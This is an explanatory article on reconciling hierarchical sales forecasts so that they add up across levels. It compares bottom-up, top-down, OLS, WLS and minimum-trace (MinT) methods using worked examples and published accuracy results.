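# Optimal reconciliation of hierarchical forecasts and its absence from the winning M5 methods

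## Why separate forecasts do not add up, and the methods used before 2007

Forecast reconciliation deals with forecasts of quantities that have to add up. A retailer needs forecasts for one product in one store to reorder stock, for a whole store to plan staffing, and for the whole chain to set a budget. Past sales at these levels necessarily add up, but forecasts made separately at each level almost never do, so the budget and the stock orders assume different future sales. From 2007, the statistician Rob Hyndman and colleagues at Monash University in Australia developed adjustments that remove the discrepancy and are optimal under stated assumptions. Yet none of the five winners of the 2020 M5 competition, which involved forecasting 42,840 series of Walmart sales, used them. The winners mostly relied on a much older method whose merits forecasters had debated since the 1950s.

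### Series that sum

If a chain sells one brand of coffee in two stores, A and B, its total weekly sales, T, are the sum of weekly sales in A and B. Series linked by addition in this way form a hierarchical time series, and the most detailed of them, here the sales of each store, are its bottom level. If the chain also sells tea, there are four bottom-level series, one for each product in each store, and an analyst can sum them by store first or by product first. Hyndman, Athanasopoulos and Shang, in *hts*, a guide to forecasting software, call such data grouped time series because the data can be split in more than one order. Their example is Australian infant deaths by state and sex. Most retail data have this form because many stores stock the same products.

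A summing matrix, S, records which series add up to which. It has one row for every series and one column for every bottom-level series, with a 1 wherever the column's series counts towards the row's and a 0 elsewhere. For T = A + B:

```
[ T ]   [ 1  1 ]
[ A ] = [ 1  0 ]  [ A ]
[ B ]   [ 0  1 ]  [ B ]
```

In matrix form, y = Sb, where y lists all the series and b lists only those at the bottom level. Forecasts are coherent if they satisfy the same equation.

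Base forecasts are the ones a forecaster makes for each series separately, before any adjustment. They need not add up, because forecasters choose a model and its settings to suit each series. One store's model may contain a trend and the other's none, while the smoother total shows a seasonal pattern that neither store's model includes. Base forecasts would be coherent if each were a weighted average of past sales, with the same weights for every series, because the sales themselves add up. Using last week's sales as the forecast for next week, at every level, is the simplest example.

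Suppose the model for the chain picks up a December rise too faint to detect in either store and gives T = 110, while the models for the stores give A = 60 and B = 40. The base forecasts for the stores sum to 100, which is 10 less than the base forecast for the chain.

How much to trust each forecast depends on its errors. Bias is the average error over many forecasts, and variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. The average squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Suppose all three base forecasts are unbiased, with error variances of 16 for T, 4 for A and 5 for B. The typical miss is then about 4 units for the chain and about 2 for each store.

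### Forecasting one level and deriving the rest

The traditional way to get coherent forecasts is to forecast a single level, then sum or split those forecasts to get the other levels. The software paper *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026) still lists three such methods: bottom-up, top-down and middle-out.

With bottom-up, the forecaster adds A = 60 and B = 40 to get a forecast of 100 for the chain, and ignores the separate forecast of 110. OTexts' *11.2 Single level approaches*, a section of an online textbook, points out that no information is lost through aggregation. Bottom-up also suits the causes of demand that matter in shops, such as price. Each product has its own price, and the textbook chapter *13 Forecasting hierarchies* describes how awkward it is to define one for "all products". A bad forecast for one item affects only that item and the sums above it, and barely changes the grand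 total.

The difficulty with bottom-up forecasting is the quality of the bottom-level data. Daily demand for one product in one store is often intermittent, meaning that many observations are zero. A seasonal pattern that is plain in the category total may be undetectable in these series, and fitting one anyway can make the forecasts worse. If the December rise in the example is real, the bottom-up forecast leaves it out.

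Errors in the store forecasts do not reliably cancel when the forecasts are added. Ma and Fildes (2021) show why in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*. The error variance of a bottom-up total is the sum of the individual error variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of errors, where covariance measures how far two errors move together. If the errors were unrelated, the bottom-up total in the example would have an error variance of 4 + 5 = 9, well below the 16 of the direct forecast. But the two stores share weather, holidays and advertising, which can make their errors move together. If the correlation between their errors exceeds about 0.78, the direct forecast has the smaller error variance.

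The top-down method instead keeps the total forecast, T = 110, and splits it between the stores, so the store forecasts depend on how it is split. Gross and Sohl (1990), in *Disaggregation Methods to Expedite Product Line Forecasting*, wanted to spare companies the work of modelling every item in a product line. They examined 21 ways of splitting a total and found two simple ones promising. To see how these two differ, suppose the stores have two weeks of history, with sales of 40 in A and 40 in B in the first week, and 72 in A and 48 in B in the second.

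- Average historical proportions: work out A's share in each week (0.50 and 0.60) and average the shares, which gives 0.55.
- Proportions of the historical averages: divide A's average sales (56) by average total sales (100), which gives 0.56 and so lends more weight to busy weeks.

Both rules assume that the future split will resemble the past one. If customers are moving from one store to the other, the store forecasts will not reflect the change. A later method, forecast proportions, addresses this. The forecaster makes base forecasts for the stores but uses them only to calculate each store's share. A has 60 of the 100 units, so it gets 60% of the 110. In a hierarchy with more levels, the forecaster repeats this step at each split and multiplies the shares on the way down. *Forecasting hierarchical time series in supply chains* (Mircetic, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, 2022) credits an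 early version to a 2001 paper by Gene Fliedner. *Hierarchical forecasts for Australian domestic tourism* (Athanasopoulos, Ahmed and Hyndman, 2009) proposed the form now in common use.

Middle-out needs at least three levels. Suppose each store sells the coffee as beans and as ground coffee, and beans have made up two thirds of A's sales. The forecaster starts with the store forecasts, adds 60 and 40 to get 100 for the chain, and splits A's 60 into 40 of beans and 20 of ground coffee. Data at the middle level are less sparse than at the bottom, and a brand-wide promotion is easier to model there than in the grand total.

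| Method | T | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts (incoherent) | 110 | 60 | 40 |
| Bottom-up | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Top-down, average historical proportions | 110 | 60.5 | 49.5 |
| Top-down, proportions of historical averages | 110 | 61.6 | 48.4 |
| Top-down, forecast proportions | 110 | 66 | 44 |
| Middle-out, starting from the stores | 100 | 60 | 40 |

None of these calculations uses the error variances of 16, 4 and 5, so all the methods would give the same answers if the forecast for the chain were ten times more reliable or ten times less.

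Top-down has a further problem, which is bias at the lower levels. Suppose that true expected sales are 60 and 40, and that the forecast of the total is right on average, at 100. A split of 0.55 then gives store A 55 units on average and store B 45, so A runs short and B overstocks week after week. Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, put this in general form. They write all the single-level methods as

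ỹ = SPŷ

where ŷ holds the base forecasts, P is a matrix that turns them into bottom-level forecasts, and S adds those up to give the coherent forecasts ỹ. For bottom-up, P just picks out the bottom level. For top-down, it multiplies the total by the chosen proportions and ignores everything else. If the base forecasts are unbiased, the coherent ones are guaranteed to be unbiased when SPS = S. Bottom-up meets this condition, and top-down fails it for any choice of proportions.

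A split can still be right by chance. Here 0.60 would remove the bias, but only until the true shares changed. The review *Forecasting* (2020) also cites later work showing that unbiased top-down forecasts are possible, so the objection applies to splitting by proportions set in advance, not to every method that starts from the total.

Crossed data limit the choice of top-down method. Forecast proportions need a single path from top to bottom, but a fixed split can go straight from the grand total to the bottom level. The M5 organisers included five top-down methods among their benchmarks on crossed Walmart data. The claim by Mircetic and colleagues that top-down works only for strict hierarchies therefore seems too restrictive. They dropped top-down when they turned to a European brewery whose 56 bottom-level series they could sum by region, distribution centre, wholesaler and product type.

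### Scoring forecasts of unequal series

Comparing these methods requires an accuracy measure that works for both a whole chain and a slow-selling product, since an error of 5 units is trivial for the first and large for the second. Scaled errors divide each series' errors by those of a naive forecast, usually "same as last period", on that series' past data.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, is the average size of the forecast errors divided by the average size of the past changes from one period to the next. A value below 1 means the errors are smaller on average than the naive method's errors on the past data. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) is the square root of the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared past change. If a store's sales have always changed by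 4 units a week and two forecasts miss by 1 and 5, the MASE is 3/4 = 0.75 and the RMSSE is about 0.90, because squaring gives the larger miss more weight.

The choice of error measure matters when demand is intermittent. The median minimises absolute error, and for a product that sells on fewer than half of all days, the median is zero. An analyst who scores by absolute error can therefore end up preferring a forecast of no sales. The mean minimises squared error. Squared error is better suited to coherent forecasts because means add up across a hierarchy and medians generally do not.

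### Decades of mixed results

*Demand Forecasting in Supply Chains* (Babai, Boylan and Rostami-Tabar, 2022) traces the dispute over the two directions to the economist Henri Theil's work in 1954. The early arguments were mostly about data. Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches argued in 1960 that detailed figures contain so many errors that forecasts from the aggregate may be more accurate. Guy Orcutt and co-authors replied in 1968 that aggregation destroys too much information.

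Most of the empirical studies that Hyndman and colleagues survey favoured bottom-up forecasting, including work on company earnings, telephone demand and national growth rates. Dangerfield and Morris (1992) ran a more systematic test. They paired series from an earlier forecasting competition to make artificial two-level hierarchies, and found bottom-up more accurate, especially when the two series in a pair were highly correlated. In the simulations for *An investigation of aggregate variable time series forecast strategies* (1999), by contrast, Fliedner found that direct forecasts of a product family's total were more accurate than those derived from item forecasts. Strong correlation between the items, positive or negative, improved the forecast of the total. But Fliedner measured accuracy only for the family, so the simulations provide little evidence about forecasts for the items a shop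 has to reorder.

Much of the disagreement over bottom-up and top-down forecasting depends on which level is scored. A small simulated case in *13 Forecasting hierarchies* has three products, one with a trend, one with a seasonal pattern and one with neither. Bottom-up has the smaller mean absolute error for every product (178, 65 and 122 units, against 203, 150 and 168 for top-down), but a much larger error for the total (340 against 206) because the trend forecast for the first product overshoots. Mircetic and colleagues found something similar in 500 simulated hierarchies, where most of the top-down variants did well only at the very top and got worse further down. Forecast proportions, which OTexts describes as usually the best of the top-down methods, did not give reliable forecasts at the bottom level in those simulations.

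Which method does better also depends on the pattern of demand. Babai and colleagues report a 2008 simulation by Viswanathan and co-authors on intermittent demand, scored at the aggregate level. Bottom-up did better when the gaps between sales were fairly regular, and top-down did better when there were many products with highly variable gaps and order sizes. In other work they cover, the two methods perform identically if every series follows one simple type of process and the forecaster smooths them all with the same constant, but in that case the forecasts would have added up anyway. Changing the method used for the base forecasts can also reverse the ranking. Ma and Fildes note that among the M5 benchmarks, bottom-up beat top-down with exponential smoothing (a weighted average that favours recent sales), while top-down did better with ARIMA (a family of models built on correlations between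 successive observations).

After nearly seventy years of such studies, Babai and colleagues still found no simple rules for choosing between bottom-up and top-down forecasting. On balance, the evidence favours bottom-up when accuracy matters at every level, but it doesn't settle which is better when only the total matters. The evidence is also a limited guide to modern retail. Ma and Fildes observe that the hierarchies in this literature were mostly small and that the methods were local, with a separate model estimated for each series. A global model, which learns one set of parameters from many series at once, can detect a seasonal pattern too faint to find in any single product, and this weakens the main argument against bottom-up.

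By the late 1990s some forecasters doubted that choosing a single level was the right approach. In *Revisiting Top-Down Versus Bottom-Up Forecasting*, Kahn suggested a hybrid, arguing that top-down did better for the aggregate and bottom-up for the lowest level. Kahn gave no procedure for building one, so a forecaster who had predicted 110 for the total and 60 and 40 for its two parts still had to discard some of those forecasts.

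## The regression method of 2011: combining forecasts from every level

Hyndman, Roman Ahmed and George Athanasopoulos supplied the missing procedure in a Monash working paper in July 2007. Han Lin Shang joined as a fourth author before a statistics journal published the paper in 2011. Hyndman and colleagues present their method, optimal combination, as an answer to Kahn's call for a hybrid. It starts from base forecasts for every series at every level and adjusts them all together, discarding none. They note its similarity to a technique that the economists Stone, Champernowne and Meade published in 1942 for balancing national accounts, where separate estimates of the parts of an economy also have to agree.

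### Base forecasts as data in a regression

A regression estimates unknown quantities from observations that contain errors. In optimal combination, the base forecasts are the observations. Let β_A and β_B stand for the true expected sales of coffee in the two stores, given everything known today. Each base forecast then equals the quantity it is meant to predict plus an error:

```
110 = β_A + β_B + ε_T
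 60 = β_A       + ε_A
 40 =       β_B + ε_B
```

There are three forecasts and only two unknowns, so the forecasts contain more information than the forecaster strictly needs. For a hierarchy of any size, the same equations are

ŷ = Sβ + ε

where S is the summing matrix and β lists the expected sales at the bottom level. If the base forecasts are unbiased, the errors ε average zero. Their variances and covariances form a matrix, Σ.

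Generalised least squares (GLS) is the standard way to solve such a system when some observations are more reliable than others. It picks the β that fits the base forecasts most closely, giving less weight to forecasts with a large error variance and allowing for errors that move together. The solution is

β̂ = (S′Σ⁻¹S)⁻¹S′Σ⁻¹ŷ

and summing gives the coherent forecasts, ỹ = Sβ̂. Everything to the left of ŷ is a choice of the matrix P from the general formula ỹ = SPŷ, and it satisfies the condition SPS = S, so unbiased base forecasts stay unbiased. Of all the linear combinations that do so, this one has the smallest variance.

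To use the formula, the forecaster has to know Σ. A hierarchy of 1,000 series has 500,500 distinct variances and covariances, far more than a few years of sales can reveal. Hyndman and colleagues got round this with an assumption about the errors: that they add up in the same way as the sales, so that ε_T = ε_A + ε_B. In that case Σ = SΩS′, where Ω is the covariance matrix of the bottom-level errors alone. When they put this into the GLS formula (with a generalised inverse, because such a Σ has no ordinary one), Ω cancels and leaves

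β̂ = (S′S)⁻¹S′ŷ

The method uses ordinary least squares (OLS), which treats every observation as equally reliable. The weights depend only on which series add up to which, so a forecaster can calculate them once and reuse them every week. The base forecasts can come from any model or from a manager's judgement.

But if the errors added up exactly, as the theorem assumes, the base forecasts would too, and there would be nothing to reconcile. In the coffee example, the base forecasts fail to add up by 10. Hyndman and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is only approximate but argue that any reasonable base forecasts come close to meeting it. Yet when the assumption holds exactly, every unbiased method, including bottom-up, returns the base forecasts unchanged, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer OLS to bottom-up.

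OLS is also optimal if the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Later accounts usually justify it this way, including Wickramasuriya's *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (2021). That condition is no more realistic, since the forecast for a chain normally misses by more units than the forecast for one of its shops. In *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies* (2015), Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues concluded that neither condition was likely to be true. As *Reconciling forecasts of infant mortality rates at national and sub-national levels* (2016) points out, OLS forecasts are still coherent without either condition, meaning that they add up, but whether they are also more accurate has to be tested.

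### Equal shares of the gap

OLS finds the coherent forecasts that change the base forecasts least, measured by the sum of the squared changes. In the coffee example, it splits the gap of 10 equally among the three forecasts. The chain's forecast falls by 3.33 to 106.67, and the store forecasts rise by 3.33 to 63.33 and 43.33. The squared changes sum to 33, compared with 100 for bottom-up and 52 for top-down with forecast proportions.

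The result for store A can also be read as a combination of two forecasts. One is the direct forecast of 60. The other comes from subtracting B's forecast from the chain's, which gives 110 − 40 = 70. OLS puts two thirds of the weight on the direct forecast and one third on the indirect one:

Ã = ⅔ × 60 + ⅓ × 70 = 63.33

Averaging forecasts from different sources usually reduces error, and Athanasopoulos and colleagues consider this a crucial reason why reconciliation improves accuracy. But averaging helps only if the weights roughly match the reliability of the forecasts. Suppose the three base errors are uncorrelated, with the variances of 16, 4 and 5 used earlier. The direct forecast for A has an error variance of 4, and the indirect one has 16 + 5 = 21. Giving the indirect forecast a third of the weight produces an error variance of (4 × 4 + 21)/9 = 4.11, slightly worse than using the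 direct forecast alone.

| Error variance | T | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Bottom-up | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| OLS | 8.11 | 4.11 | 4.44 | 16.67 |

The other two forecasts improve, and the sum is lower than with bottom-up. Whatever the variances, OLS never increases the total squared error across the hierarchy, though it can make individual forecasts less accurate. A's loss of accuracy is small here because the chain's forecast is only moderately unreliable. A's forecast gets worse whenever the chain's error variance exceeds 15, and at 40 A's error variance would rise to 6.78.

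The equal shares give stranger results as the hierarchy gets wider. For one total over n bottom-level series, Hyndman and colleagues' weights move every forecast, including the total, by 1/(n + 1) of the gap. Suppose a chain has 999 products, a direct forecast of 10,000 units for the total, and product forecasts that sum to 9,000. OLS lowers the total by one unit, to 9,999, and adds one unit to each product. It almost keeps the top forecast, as a top-down method would, but spreads the difference evenly over the products instead of in proportion to their sales. One extra unit barely changes a forecast of 200, but it raises a forecast of 0.2 to 1.2, six times the original. If the product forecasts summed to 1,000 more than the total instead, the forecast of 0.2 would fall to −0.8.

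### The simulation and the tourism study

Hyndman and colleagues first used artificial data to compare OLS with bottom-up forecasting and with top-down forecasting based on historical proportions. Their hierarchy had 15 series: a total that split into two, then four, then eight. Each of the eight bottom-level series followed a randomly chosen ARIMA process that drifted over time, with random shocks that were positively correlated between closely related series. The researchers fitted exponential smoothing models to 90 observations of every series, forecast the next ten, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The mean absolute errors, averaged here over the series at each level, were as follows.

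| Level | Top-down | Bottom-up | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 56.4 | 52.2 | 47.6 |
| 2 series | 268.1 | 31.6 | 28.7 |
| 4 series | 214.6 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| 8 series (bottom) | 134.1 | 11.1 | 9.6 |

OLS was the most accurate for all 15 series, and the differences were far too consistent to be chance. Its errors were about 9% smaller than those of bottom-up for the total and 13% smaller at the bottom level. The comparison with top-down means little. Series that drift separately do not keep stable shares of their total, so a split based on past shares was bound to fail. (Hyndman and colleagues put the average error of the best top-down method at 1.25 times that of OLS, but the errors in their own table work out at about ten times.)

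The simulation design also suited OLS. The random shocks to the eight bottom-level series had variances of 6 or 7, so no series was much harder to predict than another, and OLS lost little accuracy by treating them equally. Hyndman and colleagues tried other patterns of correlation, including negative ones, and got very similar results. They do not report a simulation in which the bottom-level series differ greatly in size, as products in a shop do.

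Their second test used real data on the number of nights Australians spent on trips within the country, from a telephone survey of about 120,000 people a year. The national total is split by four purposes of travel, then by seven states and territories, then into capital cities and other areas, which makes 89 series. They automatically selected an ARIMA model for each series and fitted it to the 24 quarters from 1998 to 2003. They then forecast up to eight quarters ahead, added one quarter of data, and repeated this until late 2009. The errors below are mean absolute percentage errors, which express each miss as a percentage of the actual figure, averaged over the eight horizons.

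| Level | Number of series | Top-down | Bottom-up | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 | 6.69 | 6.88 | 6.71 |
| Purpose of travel | 4 | 16.21 | 12.56 | 12.17 |
| States and territories | 28 | 41.14 | 31.04 | 32.82 |
| Capital city or other | 56 | 50.48 | 41.68 | 45.22 |

Here OLS was best only for the four purposes of travel. Top-down was marginally better for the national total, and bottom-up was better at both detailed levels. Overall, OLS and bottom-up did not differ significantly (p = 0.655), and both clearly beat top-down.

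The national figures for OLS and top-down are close because the two forecasts are nearly the same. In this hierarchy, OLS gives the direct national forecast 77% of the weight in the revised total, the sum of the forecasts by purpose 19%, and the two lower levels together 4%.

The bottom row is the most relevant to a retailer. Bottom-up does not change the bottom-level forecasts, so its error of 41.68 is also that of the base forecasts, and OLS raised it to 45.22. The effect varied with the horizon, with OLS raising the error from 38.60 to 44.15 one quarter ahead but lowering it from 40.47 to 37.86 four quarters ahead. Hyndman and colleagues think bottom-up did well because even the most detailed series had clear trends and seasonal patterns, and they expect it to do worse on noisier data. That may be right, but equal weighting probably contributed too. OLS does not account for the size of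 a series, so an adjustment that is trivial for holidays in Sydney can be a large percentage of business travel to Darwin.

Hyndman and colleagues concluded that their method outperformed the existing ones and recommended it for routine use in business and industry. They had strong evidence that it beat top-down forecasting with historical proportions, but less evidence that it beat bottom-up forecasting. One simulation favoured their method over bottom-up, while in another comparison the two performed about equally overall and their method was worse at the most detailed level, where a shop would use the forecasts to reorder stock.

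### Two problems left open

Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2015) ruled out the natural remedy of going back to GLS, showing in *Forecasting hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization* that Σ is impossible to estimate in practice, however long the sales history. This is because ε is the difference between a base forecast and the true expected sales, which nobody ever observes. In the guide to the *hts* software, Hyndman and colleagues warn readers not to confuse ε with the forecast error, which is the difference between a forecast and the sales that follow.

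The regression provides information about ε only through the amount by which the base forecasts fail to add up. In the coffee example this is one number a week, ε_T − ε_A − ε_B. A long record of these gaps would show how much that combination of errors varies, but Σ contains three variances and three covariances, and infinitely many versions of it would fit the record equally well. Statisticians say that Σ is not identifiable. Actual forecast errors do not identify it either, because they mix ε with the part of sales that no one could have predicted.

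An analyst can at least estimate W, the covariance matrix of the forecast errors, and Wickramasuriya later proved that replacing Σ with W gives the same reconciled forecasts. No one had shown this in 2011, so OLS was the only version of the method ready for use.

The other problem was that OLS ignores the differences in scale between levels, which adding series together necessarily creates. A textbook section, *10.8 The optimal reconciliation approach*, calls this the method's main disadvantage. *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (2026) describes a related weakness, which also affects weighted methods. Because every reconciled forecast combines all the base forecasts, a few very bad ones can spoil good ones elsewhere in the hierarchy. Equal weights don't prevent this, because a series with large past errors counts as much as one with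 small errors.

### Weighting by variance or by size

Two versions that appeared around 2014 use weighted least squares (WLS), which handles differences in scale by allowing the errors to have different variances. WLS treats the errors as uncorrelated, so neither version needs a full covariance matrix.

*Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020) rewrites the reconciliation formula as the base forecasts minus a weighted combination of the amounts by which they fail to add up. When there is one total and the errors are uncorrelated, the formula divides the gap between the total's forecast and the sum of the other forecasts in proportion to each forecast's error variance. OLS is the case where all the variances are equal, so the shares are too.

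Variance scaling takes these variances from the data. Hyndman, Lee and Wang (2014) proposed weighted least squares for this in *Fast computation of reconciled forecasts for hierarchical and grouped time series*. Because the variances of ε are unavailable, they recommended using the variance of each model's past one-step-ahead forecast errors. If the variances are 16 for the chain, 4 for store A and 5 for store B, the chain's forecast closes 16/25 of the gap by falling to 103.6. Store A's forecast rises by 1.6 and store B's by 2.

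Structural scaling needs no error history. It assumes that the bottom-level errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance, which makes the error variance of any other series proportional to the number of bottom-level series it contains. The chain contains two stores, so its assumed error variance is twice that of a single store, and its forecast is adjusted by half the gap.

| Reconciled forecast | T | A | B |
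|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 106.67 | 63.33 | 43.33 |
| WLS, structural scaling | 105 | 62.5 | 42.5 |
| WLS, variance scaling | 103.6 | 61.6 | 42 |

For the chain with 999 products, structural scaling also moves the total by half the gap, from 10,000 to 9,500, whereas OLS moved it by one unit. With more levels, the revised total is the simple average of the totals obtained by summing each level's forecasts, provided each level covers every bottom-level series once. Structural scaling corrects for size between levels but not within them, so every product still gets the same adjustment of about half a unit, whether it sells 200 units or 0.2. Variance scaling can suit the adjustment to each product, provided past errors are a fair guide to future ones. Structural scaling remains useful when there are no past errors to measure, for example because managers made the forecasts by judgement.

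Hyndman, Lee and Wang also made the calculations practical for large companies. The matrix S′S has a row and a column for every bottom-level series, and for some hierarchies the 2011 method required approximate, iterative solutions. The new algorithms exploit the regular pattern of zeros that fills most of S. They work for grouped series as well as strict hierarchies, and Wickramasuriya cites a simulation that reconciled nearly 5.5 million series in less than ten minutes. The size of a retail hierarchy was then no longer a serious obstacle to using OLS or WLS.

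Early tests of the weighted versions mostly used a different kind of hierarchy, in which a single series' monthly figures add up to quarterly and annual ones. An analyst can forecast the series at each frequency and reconcile the results with the same formulas. In the talk *Forecasting hierarchical (and grouped) time series*, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues reported results for 1,428 monthly and 756 quarterly series from the M3, an earlier forecasting competition. They used exponential smoothing for the base forecasts and measured error with a variant of the percentage error that divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

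| Method | Monthly series, monthly forecasts | Monthly series, all frequencies | Quarterly series, quarterly forecasts | Quarterly series, all frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 12.85 | 10.40 | 9.84 | 10.10 |
| Bottom-up | 12.85 | 10.21 | 9.84 | 9.35 |
| OLS | 12.68 | 9.82 | 10.28 | 9.79 |
| WLS, variance scaling | 12.40 | 9.60 | 9.70 | 9.21 |
| WLS, structural scaling | 12.30 | 9.48 | 9.78 | 9.28 |

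Both weighted versions beat OLS in every column. On the quarterly series, OLS made the most detailed forecasts worse than the base forecasts, as it had in the tourism study, but the weighted versions did not. OLS was also less accurate than bottom-up on average for these series.

The choice of weights still mattered. When Athanasopoulos and colleagues repeated the exercise with ARIMA base forecasts in their 2015 paper, structural scaling increased the mean absolute error of the quarterly forecasts by 5.5% compared with the base forecasts, while a form of variance scaling reduced it by 1.1%. Averaged over all frequencies, structural scaling reduced the error of the quarterly series by 4.9%, compared with 10.3% for bottom-up.

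*10.8 The optimal reconciliation approach* reports a test on separate series that add up, which is closer to the retail problem. It uses the Australian prison population, grouped by state, legal status and gender, and compares bottom-up with variance scaling over the eight quarters of 2015 and 2016. Variance scaling cut the mean absolute percentage error for the total from 4.58 to 2.01. At the bottom level it cut the error only from 15.87 to 14.77, and for the grouping by legal status the two methods had nearly the same error (8.12 and 8.03). The test covers one short period and fairly smooth series, so it is weak evidence about products that sell on some days and not others.

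Both weighted versions are still in standard use. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) lists them beside OLS and the later minimum trace method, MinT. But the weighted versions set every covariance to zero, so they cannot account for correlated errors between stores.

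## Minimum trace reconciliation: using the sizes and correlations of errors

MinT accounts for both the sizes of forecast errors and the correlations between them. In *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019) replaced Σ, which nobody can estimate, with W, the covariance matrix of ordinary forecast errors. They had circulated the idea in a 2015 working paper. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) still describes MinT as the state of the art for reconciling point forecasts, which are single numbers rather than ranges.

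### Dividing the gap

Every method that satisfies SPS = S closes the gap of 10 in the coffee example by subtracting a share of it from the chain's forecast and adding the rest to the store forecasts. Bottom-up subtracts the whole gap from the chain's forecast, and OLS subtracts a third of it. MinT sets the shares to minimize the error variances of the reconciled forecasts.

Store A's base forecast has an error variance of 4. If the forecaster raises it by a share b of the gap, and the base errors are uncorrelated, its error variance becomes

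4 − 8b + 25b²

The 25 is the variance of the gap, 16 + 4 + 5. The middle term reduces A's error variance because A's own error contributes to the gap, so closing the gap corrects part of that error. The last term increases the variance because the gap also contains the errors of the chain and store B, and some of these end up in A's forecast. A's error variance is lowest at b = 4/25. The same calculation gives 5/25 for B and 16/25 for the chain.

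These shares add up to one, so the forecasts remain coherent when each receives its own best adjustment. The chain's forecast falls by 6.4 to 103.6, and the store forecasts rise to 61.6 and 42. Variance scaling gave the same figures, as it always does when the errors are uncorrelated.

| Error variance | T | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Bottom-up | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
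| OLS | 8.11 | 4.11 | 4.44 | 16.67 |
| MinT | 5.76 | 3.36 | 4.00 | 13.12 |

MinT has the lowest variance in every column. Its total is also an average of two forecasts, each weighted by its precision (the inverse of its error variance). The direct forecast of 110 has a variance of 16 and the bottom-up forecast of 100 has a variance of 9, so their weights are 9/25 and 16/25, and the average is 103.6. For store A, MinT puts 84% of the weight on the direct forecast of 60 and 16% on the indirect forecast of 70, whereas OLS put a third on the indirect forecast.

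*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* proves that this holds for any hierarchy. For each bottom-level series, it combines the direct forecast with indirect ones derived from the aggregates, using weights from a formula that Bates and Granger published in 1969 for averaging rival forecasts. Solving this problem separately for each series gives exactly the MinT forecasts. If W is known and the base forecasts are unbiased, MinT therefore never gives up accuracy on one series to improve another, and a retailer that cared more about its best-selling products would get the same forecasts.

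### The general formula

For larger hierarchies the derivation uses matrices. The reconciled forecasts are ỹ = SPŷ, as before (newer papers write G for P). Actual sales already add up, so if SPS = S, multiplying them by SP leaves them unchanged. The reconciled errors are therefore SP times the base errors, and their covariance matrix is

SPWP′S′

The diagonal of this matrix holds the error variance of each reconciled forecast. The sum of the diagonal is the trace, which gives the method its name. Among all matrices P that satisfy the condition, the trace is smallest when

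P = (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹

This is the GLS formula of 2011 with W in place of Σ. *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation* (2024) identifies a gap in the original proof and gives a different proof, so the formula still holds. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026) show in *Hierarchical forecasting* that the condition SPS = S is sufficient but not necessary for unbiased forecasts, so MinT is the best of a class that excludes some unbiased methods.

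The same forecasts also come from subtracting a weighted share of each gap:

ỹ = ŷ − WU(U′WU)⁻¹U′ŷ

Here U′ŷ lists the gaps, one for each aggregated series, and U′WU is their covariance matrix. WU contains the covariance of each forecast's error with each gap. In the coffee example there is one gap, and U′ is the row (1, −1, −1). This version is easier to compute because the only matrix to invert, U′WU, has one row per aggregated series, and most series in a retail hierarchy are at the bottom level.

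Nguyen and colleagues point out that the weights are the coefficients from regressing each series' past errors on the past gaps. Suppose the chain's actual sales have fallen short of its forecast by an average of 0.64 units for every unit by which that forecast exceeded the sum of the store forecasts. If the chain's forecast is now 10 units above that sum, MinT lowers it by 6.4.

### When errors move together

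If the errors of stores A and B instead have a covariance of 2, perhaps because both stores lose customers in bad weather, the variance of the gap rises from 25 to 29. The shares become 16/29 for the chain, (4 + 2)/29 for A and (5 + 2)/29 for B, which gives forecasts of 104.48, 62.07 and 42.41. The store errors now cancel less when added, so the bottom-up total has an error variance of 13 instead of 9, and MinT gives more weight to the direct forecast for the chain.

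| Method, with a covariance of 2 | Sum of error variances |
|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 25 |
| Bottom-up | 22 |
| OLS | 15.33 |
| WLS, variance scaling | 13.58 |
| MinT | 13.24 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the right variances. Adding the covariance reduces the sum by only another 2.5%.

Errors for the chain and its own stores are also correlated, for a different reason. If an unexpected coach party stops at store A, the sales of both A and the chain exceed their forecasts by the same amount. Suppose such surprises add 3 to the error variance of each. MinT still gives 103.6, 61.6 and 42, because an error that affects A and the chain equally does not change the gap. The part of sales that no one could have predicted therefore cancels out of the formula, which is why W can replace Σ.

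Variance scaling ignores the covariance between A and the chain, so it does not cancel the surprises. It now gives 103.87, 62.26 and 41.61, moving A's forecast further because A's errors are larger, even though that forecast is no worse than before. When a product sells only on some days, much of its forecast error is probably unpredictable in this way, so in retail MinT has an advantage over variance scaling in principle, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate the covariances.

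### Estimating W

*Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* lists five common versions of W. The first three, the OLS and WLS methods, are special cases of MinT.

| Version | What W contains | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | The identity matrix | Uncorrelated errors with equal variances |
| WLS, structural scaling | The number of bottom-level series in each series, on the diagonal | Uncorrelated bottom-level errors with equal variances |
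| WLS, variance scaling | The variance of each series' past errors, on the diagonal | Uncorrelated errors with unequal variances |
| Sample covariance | All the variances and covariances of past errors | Enough history to estimate every entry |
| Shrinkage | The sample covariance with smaller covariances | Correlated errors, but too little history to measure each correlation well |

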